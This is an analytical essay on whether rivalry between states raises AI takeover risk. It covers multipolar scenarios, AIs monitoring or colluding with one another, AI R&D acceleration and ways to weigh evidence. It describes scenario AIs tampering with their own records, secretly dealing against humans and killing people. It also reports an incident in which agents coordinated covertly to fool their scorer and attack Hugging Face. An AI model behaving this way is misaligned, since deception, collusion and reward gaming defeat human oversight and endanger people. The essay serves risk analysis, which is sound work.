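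## Several AI systems and rival states

Rival governments are unlikely to share their most powerful AI systems, and some people find this reassuring. If an American system and a Chinese one distrust each other as much as their owners do, each might expose the other's attempt to take control. Others expect the rivalry to do harm, because it makes the systems compete in ways humans can't stop.

The reassuring view rests on three premises and a conclusion:

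1. Rival states build AI systems with different goals.
2. These systems watch one another and can tell when one is preparing to take over.
3. A system that notices this opposes it or warns humans.
4. No system can therefore take over unnoticed and unopposed.

This can work even if none of the systems is aligned. A misaligned American AI would lose everything if a misaligned Chinese one took over, so it would have its own reason to raise the alarm. The researcher Brian Tomasik compares this to a dictatorship. Everyone who works for the dictator may wish him gone, but nobody wants to be the first to suggest a coup, because a colleague might report it to save himself.

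### Whether a second system would survive

A rival AI can't act as a check if the leading one disables it first. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a contest between attack and defence. They assume that the first powerful AI attacks its competitors as soon as it can, and that the next one prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first AI ends up alone if

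attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. With a lag of 60 days, the second AI would be ready on day 70, long after the attack. With a lag of 15 days, it would be ready on day 25 and survive.

The length of takeoff cancels out of the inequality because both AIs go through it. Speed still matters indirectly, since an AI that is further beyond human ability would probably need less time to attack. If an attack took three days and a defence took one day, a 15-day lag would be fatal.

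If a rival state's spies stole the leading model, they might cut the lag from 60 days to 15, and two systems would survive instead of one. But the rival would then be running a copy of the system it was supposed to keep in check.

### How different the systems would be

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, so a single superintelligence would probably not be on humanity's side, but about a tenth of the systems in a large population would be.

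A rivalry between two states doesn't produce a large population of AI systems, though. If each system had a 10% chance of being aligned, two built independently would give a 19% chance that at least one was. If one was a stolen copy of the other, the chance would remain 10%.

Even without theft, developers in different countries read much of the same research and train their models on much of the same text. A flaw in a common method could give their systems similar unintended goals. Kokotajlo thinks that, more likely than not, either one AI or family of copies will be well ahead of the others when it matters, or the leading AIs will be similar enough to avoid serious conflict. Tomasik expects more variety. He points out that humans are nearly clones of one another and learn from similar experiences, but still differ significantly in values.

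Similar goals don't guarantee cooperation. If two AIs each want to control all the world's chips, they have a strong reason to fight each other. AIs with quite different plans for the world might still agree that humans shouldn't decide what happens to it.

### Whether rivals would notice

States hide their best AI from their enemies, so a rival's AI would see little of the systems it was supposed to monitor. A government could monitor its own systems much better by having several of them watch one another. Tomasik compares this to "coup-proofing", in which a ruler sets up parallel armies and security services that spy on each other. Saddam Hussein, for example, kept a Republican Guard separate from Iraq's regular army. Coup-proofing often makes armed forces less effective, and a state that fears losing an AI race might limit monitoring among its own systems to avoid a similar handicap.

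Even with good access, one AI may be unable to prove that another is misaligned. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario set mainly in 2027, the American government orders two companies' AIs to test each other for misalignment. Elara-3, which is aligned, correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 is more capable and has tampered with its own records, and it casts so much suspicion on Elara-3 that human experts find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but by then it has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it.

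According to the scenario, an aligned AI has an advantage in such a contest because false stories eventually contradict the facts. This is a reasonable hope if investigators have plenty of time, but in the scenario they have about a week.

### Deals that leave humans out

Kokotajlo's main objection concerns what an AI would do after noticing a rival's plans. He claims AIs will probably cooperate well enough with each other that humans can't stay in control by playing them off against one another. He compares them to the European colonial powers, which fought constantly but still divided much of the world between them. In 1900, Russia and Japan both sent troops to help put down the Boxer uprising in China, and less than four years later they were at war with each other, largely on Chinese soil.

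But weaker parties have sometimes survived between rivals. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British and French colonies partly because neither empire wanted the other to have it, though it lost a great deal of territory. This history supports Kokotajlo's claim that rivals can cooperate at a third party's expense, but it doesn't show that they always will.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has one ending in which rival AIs collude against humans. In 2028, the American system, Agent-5, is far more capable than its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2. Only DeepCent-2 understands that Agent-5 is gathering power, but it is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and doesn't warn anyone. Instead, the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 then persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying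 weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both governments take humans out of military decisions and set up zones where AI runs the factories, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year.

In 2029, the AIs propose peace. Both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations but really serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone. In this story, the two systems have different goals and one sees what the other is doing, so the protective argument fails only because DeepCent-2 gains more from a deal than from raising the alarm. The arms race gives the AIs factories and weapons, and the treaty then removes any rival that could have opposed Consensus-1.

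The outcome depends on both systems being misaligned. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally Deep-2 must also deal with Elara-3, which reports their offer to the White House. The three AIs agree to give 50% of space to Deep-2 and 25% to Agent-4, with Elara-3 looking after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Humanity survives but loses three quarters of its potential. The author thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and says he chose this branch largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo comments that the United States might also have kept racing and won.

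### Why the AIs might fail to agree

AIs that plan to betray humans also have to worry about being betrayed by each other. Suppose two AIs make a deal. If both keep it, each has a 50% chance of controlling the future. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer has a 55% chance and its partner has 10%. If both betray, each has 20%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the deal fails.

If betrayal carried a penalty of eight percentage points, perhaps because the AIs had made themselves dependent on one another, an AI whose partner kept the deal would get 50% by keeping it and 47% by betraying. Betrayal would still be better if the partner betrayed, yielding 12% rather than 10%. Each AI would then keep the deal if it thought the other was more than 40% likely to keep it.

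In both scenarios, the AIs solve the problem by building a new system that enforces the agreement. Building it takes time and hardware. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs wait nearly a year for enough new chips, while inspectors shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. If either side gained a decisive advantage in that year, it could break the deal.

Rivalry between states could make deals between AI systems harder. Systems on separate military networks would have trouble finding each other, checking each other's promises and proving that a message wasn't a trick by the enemy's intelligence service. Governments that negotiate with each other could still preserve these obstacles by not letting their AIs communicate in private or design each other's replacements.

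### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The best evidence on unauthorised cooperation between AI systems comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps). OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them met on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices but took no payment from the company.

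Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, and they wanted to fool the automated program they expected to score them. They divided up the work and took assignments from a few coordinators. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, even though they realised it was unethical and outside their task.

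This counts against the idea that AIs will readily report one another. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, eleven days after the first message on the board. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of raising an effective alarm, the chance that none would do so would be about six in a million. If they were copies that all made the same decision, it would be 99%. A thousand copies can therefore do a thousand times as much work as one but may be no more likely to raise an alarm. However, nobody had asked these agents to watch each other, and agents given that task might have behaved differently.

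Wijk and colleagues faced a similar problem in their investigation. They had so much text to analyse that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

The incident is much weaker evidence about AI systems owned by hostile states. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one OpenAI model, and nearly all the others were copies of a second. Their goals were also compatible, since an agent that learned how to fool the scorer lost nothing by telling the others, whereas two states' systems fighting over the same territory can't both win. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of their willingness to help. No owner was trying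 to keep the agents loyal against an enemy, as a defence ministry would. Even so, their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

The comparison is closer if one state runs a stolen copy of another's model, or if one army uses thousands of copies of the same model. The agents could then recognise each other and might reason alike, although their instructions would still differ.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the incident feels like more than half of the way from the AI cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover, beginning with control of the AI company itself. She thinks that within another six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company. This is her personal view, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance to a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test,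 and many abandoned the attack when their runs ended. But the incident shows that AI systems can cooperate on a large scale against a developer's wishes without being superintelligent.

### Rivals that can't afford to wait

Competition might force AIs to attack before they are ready, which would reveal them. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of defeating humanity today, and this chance doubles every year until it reaches 100%. After defeating humanity, the AI would have to defeat all the other AIs, and each AI has an equal chance of winning. Its overall chance is therefore its chance against humanity divided by the total number of AIs.

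| Growth in the number of AIs, starting from one | Overall chance now | After one year | Best time to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 2% | 2.7% | After six years, at about 9% |
| Tripling every year | 2% | 1.3% | Now |

If the number of AIs triples every year, weak AIs would keep making hopeless attempts at takeover, and people would get many warnings. AIs might also help humans stop whichever system came closest to winning. This argument is a good reply to scenarios in which dozens of hostile AIs quietly gain power for decades. It is weaker if the AIs can pool their knowledge and agree to wait, or if they would be content with a share of the future.

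An early takeover attempt could also set off a war between states. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over. They act anyway because Elara-3 is improving faster than they are, and they stir up other countries' fear of American dominance. Iran then attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates with drones. The United States retaliates but doesn't escalate, so the two AIs don't get the war they need and offer a deal instead. A more frightened government might have escalated. Whether early attacks help humanity therefore depends partly on whether governments can tell if a provocation came from an AI or an enemy.

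Rivalry between conquerors had a similar effect in Mexico. Cortés acted against the wishes of the governor of Cuba and was eager to conquer the Aztecs before another European could, so he attacked with a force that might well have lost. In 1520, the governor sent a larger force to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited most of the survivors. In Peru, two Spanish factions fought a civil war while Manco Inca was still in revolt.

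The conquerors' haste improved the defenders' chances, but the Spaniards' quarrels didn't save either empire. This history is only a rough guide to rival AIs, because the Spaniards shared a king, a religion and a language, and soldiers on the losing side could join the winner. That made them more like copies of one company's model than like the systems of two hostile states.

### Automated War

AIs could also be dangerous because they are bad at making deals. Sammy Martin, who with Sam Clarke compared the seven takeover scenarios, proposed another called "Automated War". States give AI systems control of drone armies, automatic factories and surveillance for national defence. The systems faithfully pursue their owners' goals but are bad at understanding each other and at predicting who would win a fight. Testing doesn't reveal this flaw. Once the systems act with little human feedback, the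 flaw leads to arms races and then to ruinous wars that the AIs have committed in advance to fighting.

If two AIs each modestly overestimate their chances of winning a war, that could be enough to prevent a bargain, as it could between an AI and humanity. Suppose the two AIs are equally strong and a war would destroy a fifth of what they dispute. If each puts its own chance of winning at 65% instead of 50%, no peaceful split can satisfy both.

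Whether this is a takeover depends partly on who can stop the war. If the two governments could order their systems to stand down but chose to keep fighting, it would be a human war with very destructive weapons. In Martin's scenario, the systems can't simply be told to stand down once they act against their owners' interests, so they are no longer faithful in the most important respect. If both governments want peace and their AIs keep fighting, humans have lost control of the war, but it is an AI takeover only if AIs also control what comes afterwards.

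Rivalry between states is essential to this scenario, whereas in *AI 2027* it mainly helps two AIs that already want power. The two scenarios also make opposite assumptions about how well AIs deal with one another. Better bargaining between AIs would help prevent Automated War, but it could make a secret deal against humans easier. Governments would need AI systems that can settle disputes without hiding the terms from the people they work for.

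### Competition without a conspiracy

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who devised the Production Web and flash economy scenarios, worries about multipolar failures, in which many systems together cause a disaster that none of them planned. In the Production Web, automated companies link up into an economy beyond human control. Critch emphasises that this doesn't depend on any particular company. If one automates more slowly, a competitor takes its customers, so fixing a single company or AI changes little.

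Having rival AIs watch each other doesn't help here, because there is no secret plan to expose. Shareholders and customers benefit, and regulators come to serve the industry. In a variant Martin suggests, the companies' systems keep trying to defraud one another and eventually attack each other physically, killing people as a side effect. Rivalry between states makes both versions more likely if it stops governments from agreeing on limits for their companies.

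Tomasik also expects people to lose control through the chaotic interaction of many AI systems over time, much as companies and countries rise and fall. He thinks this is more likely than conquest by one AI. He believes having AIs monitor each other might work for a while but not forever, since most dictatorships eventually face a coup or a revolution. On this view, keeping AI divided between rival states would only delay a takeover. The delay would be most useful while AIs still relied on people for electricity and hardware.

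## How the answer changes with the weight given to each threat model

Two people who agree about how conflict affects each kind of takeover can still disagree about whether conflict raises the overall risk if they expect different kinds of takeover. The table gives the likely effects of conflict in each of the four families of threat model.

| Family | Upstream effect | Downstream effect | Likely direction | Confidence |
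|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rise | Rivalry tempts developers to skip checks, but a war that destroys chip factories could delay or prevent the AI. | Conflict changes little, because an AI with a decisive advantage wins even against a united humanity. | Rivalry probably raises the risk, while a very destructive war could lower it. | Low, because nobody has measured how much care developers give up under pressure. |
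| Partial advantage | A hurried government may give a poorly tested system weapons or factories. | The effect could be large, because an AI that would lose to a united humanity can win if one bloc helps it. | Conflict raises the risk. | Moderate, because wartime suspicion might stop an AI from outside finding allies. |
| Gradual loss of control | Governments that fear a rival regulate less and leave more decisions to AI. | War makes it dangerous to switch systems off, so people find it harder to take decisions back. | Conflict raises the risk unless it wrecks the power stations and data centres that AI needs. | Moderate about the direction but low about the size, because commerce alone might have the same result. |
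| Several AI systems | Rival states build and arm separate systems, which also makes it harder for one to dominate. | Hostile owners may keep their AIs from making deals, but they also struggle to agree on a joint shutdown. | Conflict probably raises the risk. | Low, because the best evidence of AIs cooperating comes from copies of one company's models. |

### Adding up the threat models

Let a threat model's weight be the probability that it describes the world people end up in, and its risk the probability of takeover if it does. Then

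net effect = Σ (weight × change in risk) + Σ (change in weight × risk under conflict),

where Σ means adding up over all the threat models, and the weights are those of the calmer world. The sum on the left covers what conflict does within each threat model. The sum on the right covers how conflict changes which threat model comes true, which P = M × S leaves out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that conflict lowers the risk from a fast rise by two percentage points because wars destroy chips. Suppose it also raises the risk by three points for a partial advantage and by five for gradual or multipolar scenarios, which this example treats as one group. If conflict does not change the weight given to each threat model, two people with different weights get these results.

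| Threat model | Change in risk | Contribution with weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 | Contribution with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rise | −0.02 | −0.006 | −0.016 |
| Partial advantage | +0.03 | +0.009 | +0.003 |
| Gradual or multipolar | +0.05 | +0.020 | +0.005 |
| Net effect | | +0.023 | −0.008 |

The sign changes because the person in the last column puts most of the weight on the only threat model in which conflict helps. If the other two groups split the remaining weight evenly, the net effect is zero when the fast rise has a weight of two thirds.

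This disagreement about weights can change the sign of the net effect only because one of the effects is negative. If conflict instead raised the risk from a fast rise by six points, as in the earlier example of careless developers, it would increase the overall risk whatever the weights. People who expect a fast rise and think conflict reduces the risk therefore need to argue that war's damage to AI development outweighs the carelessness that rivalry encourages.

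Suppose rivalry also speeds up takeoff, moving 0.1 of weight from the gradual group to the fast rise. The person who started with 0.8 on the fast rise then has no weight left on the gradual group. If the risk under conflict is 0.20 for a fast rise and 0.10 for the gradual group, the move adds 0.1 × 0.20 and removes 0.1 × 0.10, an increase of 0.010. The net effect of conflict goes from −0.008 to +0.002, because conflict still lowers the risk given a fast rise but now also makes that more dangerous scenario more likely.

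This reversal happens only if the fast rise is more than eight percentage points riskier than the gradual group. For someone who thinks both are equally dangerous, the net effect stays at −0.008. If rivalry slowed takeoff and so moved the same weight in the other direction, the net effect would be −0.018.

### How fast AI is improving

The weight given to a fast rise should depend partly on how fast AI is improving now. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI is expected to complete with a given reliability. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon at 80% reliability rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the new estimates for 14 models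 mostly fell within the old margins of error.

A set of tasks can't show how good an AI is once the AI can do nearly all of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

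Increasing the time horizon by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier rise may have overstated the gain in ability, while recent progress on longer tasks has been harder to achieve.

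Naam argues that the charts exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He uses figures Google and OpenAI have published about AI inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the models completed research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's.

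If real work followed the same trend as the benchmark, doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 20 months. But Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. This is a serious objection to using the benchmark trend to predict when superintelligence will arrive. It isn't decisive, since researchers may give better models harder or vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

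### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to report how much their systems help build the next ones. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in an unpublished version of that report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

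METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

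METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace has exactly doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company can spend more on experiments and staff as well as on training compute.

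AI does not yet run this research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR they mainly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

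Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

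Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research at a leading company, but by November that claim looks doubtful. The evidence for a real acceleration is fairly good, but it comes from one company, about a year of data, and tasks that are easy to score.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubled pace makes a fast rise more plausible, but the pace could settle at that level. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

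- how much research effort improves algorithms, which they put at about 1
- how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research effort
- how much better algorithms raise the index, which they put at about 6.5

The unknown quantity, the increase in research effort per index point, therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. By their estimate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. At 15% a point, those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. Above 15%, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

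Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive when its models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, and 9% growth compounded over 16 points gives a factor of four. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, so 9% may be too high. But it is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have raised productivity more than the early ones.

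Newer self-reports are higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the internal model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

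Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be short. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of its own development that are easy to check, but the other parts then hold it back. If software already uses its chips at 50% efficiency, for example, research can at most double that. They also think AI could accelerate in narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, before broader ones.

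The narrow case matters most for the weights. An AI that was far better than people at writing and attacking software but poor at judging plans would be dangerous, but it would probably need people to supply much of what it lacked, so its advantage would be partial rather than decisive. Faster progress in narrow abilities could therefore increase the weight on the partial-advantage threat model, in which human division matters most, unless those abilities soon helped the AI acquire broader ones.

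### Whether one developer will pull far ahead

Rapid progress doesn't mean that one system will end up far ahead of the rest, because all the leading developers may be progressing rapidly. Suppose each normally gains 15 points a year on a capability index, and the leader is five points, or four months, ahead. If AI doubles everyone's pace, the lead stays at five points but shrinks to two months. If AI doubles only the leader's pace, the lead grows to 20 points after a year.

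Naam mentions a rule of thumb that a gain of five points on Epoch's index means an AI can do tasks twice as long. By that rule, the leader's AI could handle tasks twice as long as its rival's when everyone speeds up, and 16 times as long when only the leader does. The leader progresses at the same pace in both cases, so we can't tell which case we are in by measuring its progress.

The gaps between developers are better evidence, and they have been narrow. Naam says that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the best models from other companies. If that is right, the companies then in front couldn't keep their lead. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States, which suggests that the gap between countries was also small. Neither example shows how far apart developers would be after AI had automated most of their research.

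Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic could be improving faster than other developers, but METR says that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Public comparisons can also fail to show a lead, because developers have newer models they haven't released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A rival may have equally strong unreleased models, in which case the gap is no larger than it looks. But a government or company that relies on public scores might not notice for months that a developer had moved far ahead.

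Anthropic's reason for the redactions also bears on how long a lead would last. It wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which suggests it believes it has useful methods that its rivals lack but could copy if they knew about them. Such methods could produce a lead, but that lead could end if spies or departing employees revealed what Anthropic redacted and rivals copied it.

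Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress became self-sustaining, small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power. Today's narrow gaps are therefore good evidence against one system dominating soon, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after that point. These gaps also make it more important which developer reaches it first and how soon the next one follows.

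### What forecasters and researchers expect

Forecasts of an acceleration differ widely, partly because they concern different events. *AI 2027*, at the fast end, originally forecast that AI would be doing software tasks several months long by now and more than a year long by the end of 2027. Naam estimates that this is over 100 times what AI manages in real research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation from METR's report could mean that AI fully automates its own improvement in less than a year, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

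Other forecasters were more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR pilot study from August 2025 in which forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute, a measure combining hardware and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Those estimates came before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, which some well-informed people underestimated. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is a reason to give the cautious forecasts less weight than they had a year ago, but a doubled pace on one company's index is still far from the tripled growth in effective compute that the experts and superforecasters thought unlikely.

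Unlike these forecasts, the August 2020 survey whose averages Clarke and Martin reported covered which kind of takeover is most likely. Of the 135 researchers who received it, 75 replied. Their individual answers varied far more than the averages suggest. Nearly all respondents (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, while every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69% had become less convinced of the superintelligence scenario, but they answered long before the recent evidence on AI-assisted research.

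The survey's figures can't serve directly as weights because respondents assumed that a catastrophe had already happened, and a dangerous scenario accounts for more catastrophes than a safer one that is equally likely. To get the weights, one can divide each scenario's share of catastrophes by the probability that it leads to catastrophe, then scale the results to add up to 1.

The survey gave 16% to a superintelligence, 16% to part 2 of Christiano's story and 18% to part 1. Suppose these stand for a fast rise, a partial advantage and gradual loss, with invented risks of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Dividing each percentage by its risk and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives weights of about 0.22, 0.29 and 0.49. With the effects assumed earlier (−0.02, +0.03 and +0.05), conflict would raise the overall risk by about 2.9 percentage points.

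A respondent who gave 70% to the fast rise and 15% to each of the other two would have weights of about 0.58, 0.17 and 0.25, and the net effect would still be an increase of about 0.6 points. Under these assumptions, even someone who thinks most AI catastrophes would come from a sudden superintelligence could conclude that conflict slightly raises the total risk.

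## Observations that would show whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk

The examples above used invented figures for how much conflict changes the risk. Observations could in principle replace some of those figures, but many events in the news would not help. An event is evidence that rivalry between states raises the risk of takeover only if it is more likely in a world where rivalry raises the risk than in one where rivalry lowers it. A president's speech in favour of safe AI is almost no evidence either way, because presidents would give such speeches in both worlds.

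### What one delay is worth

Suppose a leading developer delays a release although a rival is close behind. If rivalry raises the risk, partly by making developers hurry, such a delay should be fairly unusual, say with a probability of 0.3. If rivalry lowers the risk, perhaps because nervous governments insist on more checks, the probability might be 0.5. Someone who starts out thinking "raises" twice as likely as "lowers" should then update as follows:

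new odds = old odds × P(delay if rivalry raises risk) / P(delay if rivalry lowers risk) = 2 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 1.2.

The odds fall from 2:1 to 1.2:1, so the probability of "raises" drops from 67% to 55%. If the developer releases on time, the evidence ratio is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and the odds rise to 2.8:1. Anyone who counts a delay as evidence against "raises" therefore has to count an on-time release as evidence for it, though here it would be weaker evidence.

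A second, independent delay would lower the odds to 0.72 to 1. But two companies often delay because of the same scare. If the second delay had a probability of 0.8 under "raises" and 0.9 under "lowers", given the first, the odds would fall only to about 1.07 to 1.

These odds leave out the view that rivalry hardly matters. Some observations would favour that view over both of the others, such as finding that developers test their models for just as long when relations between states are bad as when they are good.

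### Six indicators

Each indicator below concerns one channel, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk overall. For instance, testing time mostly reflects upstream effects, and incident reports mostly reflect downstream ones.

| What to measure | Sign that rivalry raises the risk | Sign that rivalry lowers the risk | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of safety testing before release | Testing gets shorter when a foreign rival is close. | Testing gets longer, because governments insist on it. | Automated tests take less time whoever is close. |
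| Safety rules that officials waive or add on national-security grounds | They waive more than they add. | They add more, including rules against misalignment. | Officials who dislike rules may use the rival as an excuse. |
| Share of serious AI incidents that a state reports to its rival within three days | The share falls when relations get worse. | The share holds up or rises, because each side fears the other's accidents. | Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. |
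| Military decisions that need a person's approval before, during and a year after a crisis | People lose the power to refuse and don't get it back. | People keep it, because commanders fear hacked systems. | Better AI might replace reviewers in peacetime too. |
| Time between a developer finding a failure and outsiders learning of it | It grows as governments treat AI as a military secret. | It shrinks, because governments demand reports. | Companies also hide failures from competitors and courts. |
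| Forecasts of AI takeover with and without a great power war | Forecasters give a higher chance with a war. | They give a lower chance with a war. | Rapid AI progress could cause both war and takeover. |

Commercial competition affects nearly all of these measures, so it helps to compare cases where only one kind of rival is close. The table gives invented average testing times for one American developer.

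| | No American competitor close | American competitor close |
|---|---|---|
| No Chinese competitor close | 60 days | 40 days |
| Chinese competitor close | 57 days | 38 days |

A close American competitor shortens testing by about 20 days, while a close Chinese one shortens it by only two or three. Someone who compared only the total testing times, 38 days and 60 days, would conclude that there was a race but might blame the wrong competitor.

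Real data would be much noisier. If testing times typically varied by 15 days for unrelated reasons, ten releases with a close American competitor and ten without one would be enough to reveal a 20-day effect. Detecting a three-day effect with the confidence usually expected of an experiment would take nearly 400 releases in each group. Leading developers won't release that many models before the question is out of date. A small effect of rivalry between states on testing could therefore exist without being detected.

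### Forecasts with and without a war

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Ord comes close to making such a forecast when he guesses that a tenth of existential risk would disappear if we knew the great powers would stay at peace, but his guess covers every kind of catastrophe. It would be more useful to estimate the chance of an AI takeover by 2050 if a great power war comes first, and the chance if there is no such war.

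Even perfect answers could be misleading, for example if fast and slow AI progress were equally likely and war had no effect on takeover.

| AI progress | Chance of war | Chance of takeover, with or without war |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 15% |
| Slow | 20% | 5% |

Most of the wars happen in worlds with fast progress, which are also more dangerous. A forecaster who understood this would correctly give an 11.7% chance of takeover with a war and 9.3% without. The 2.4-percentage-point gap comes entirely from fast progress. Organisers could remove it by asking separately about fast and slow progress, or by asking about a war with a cause unrelated to AI, such as a collision between warships.

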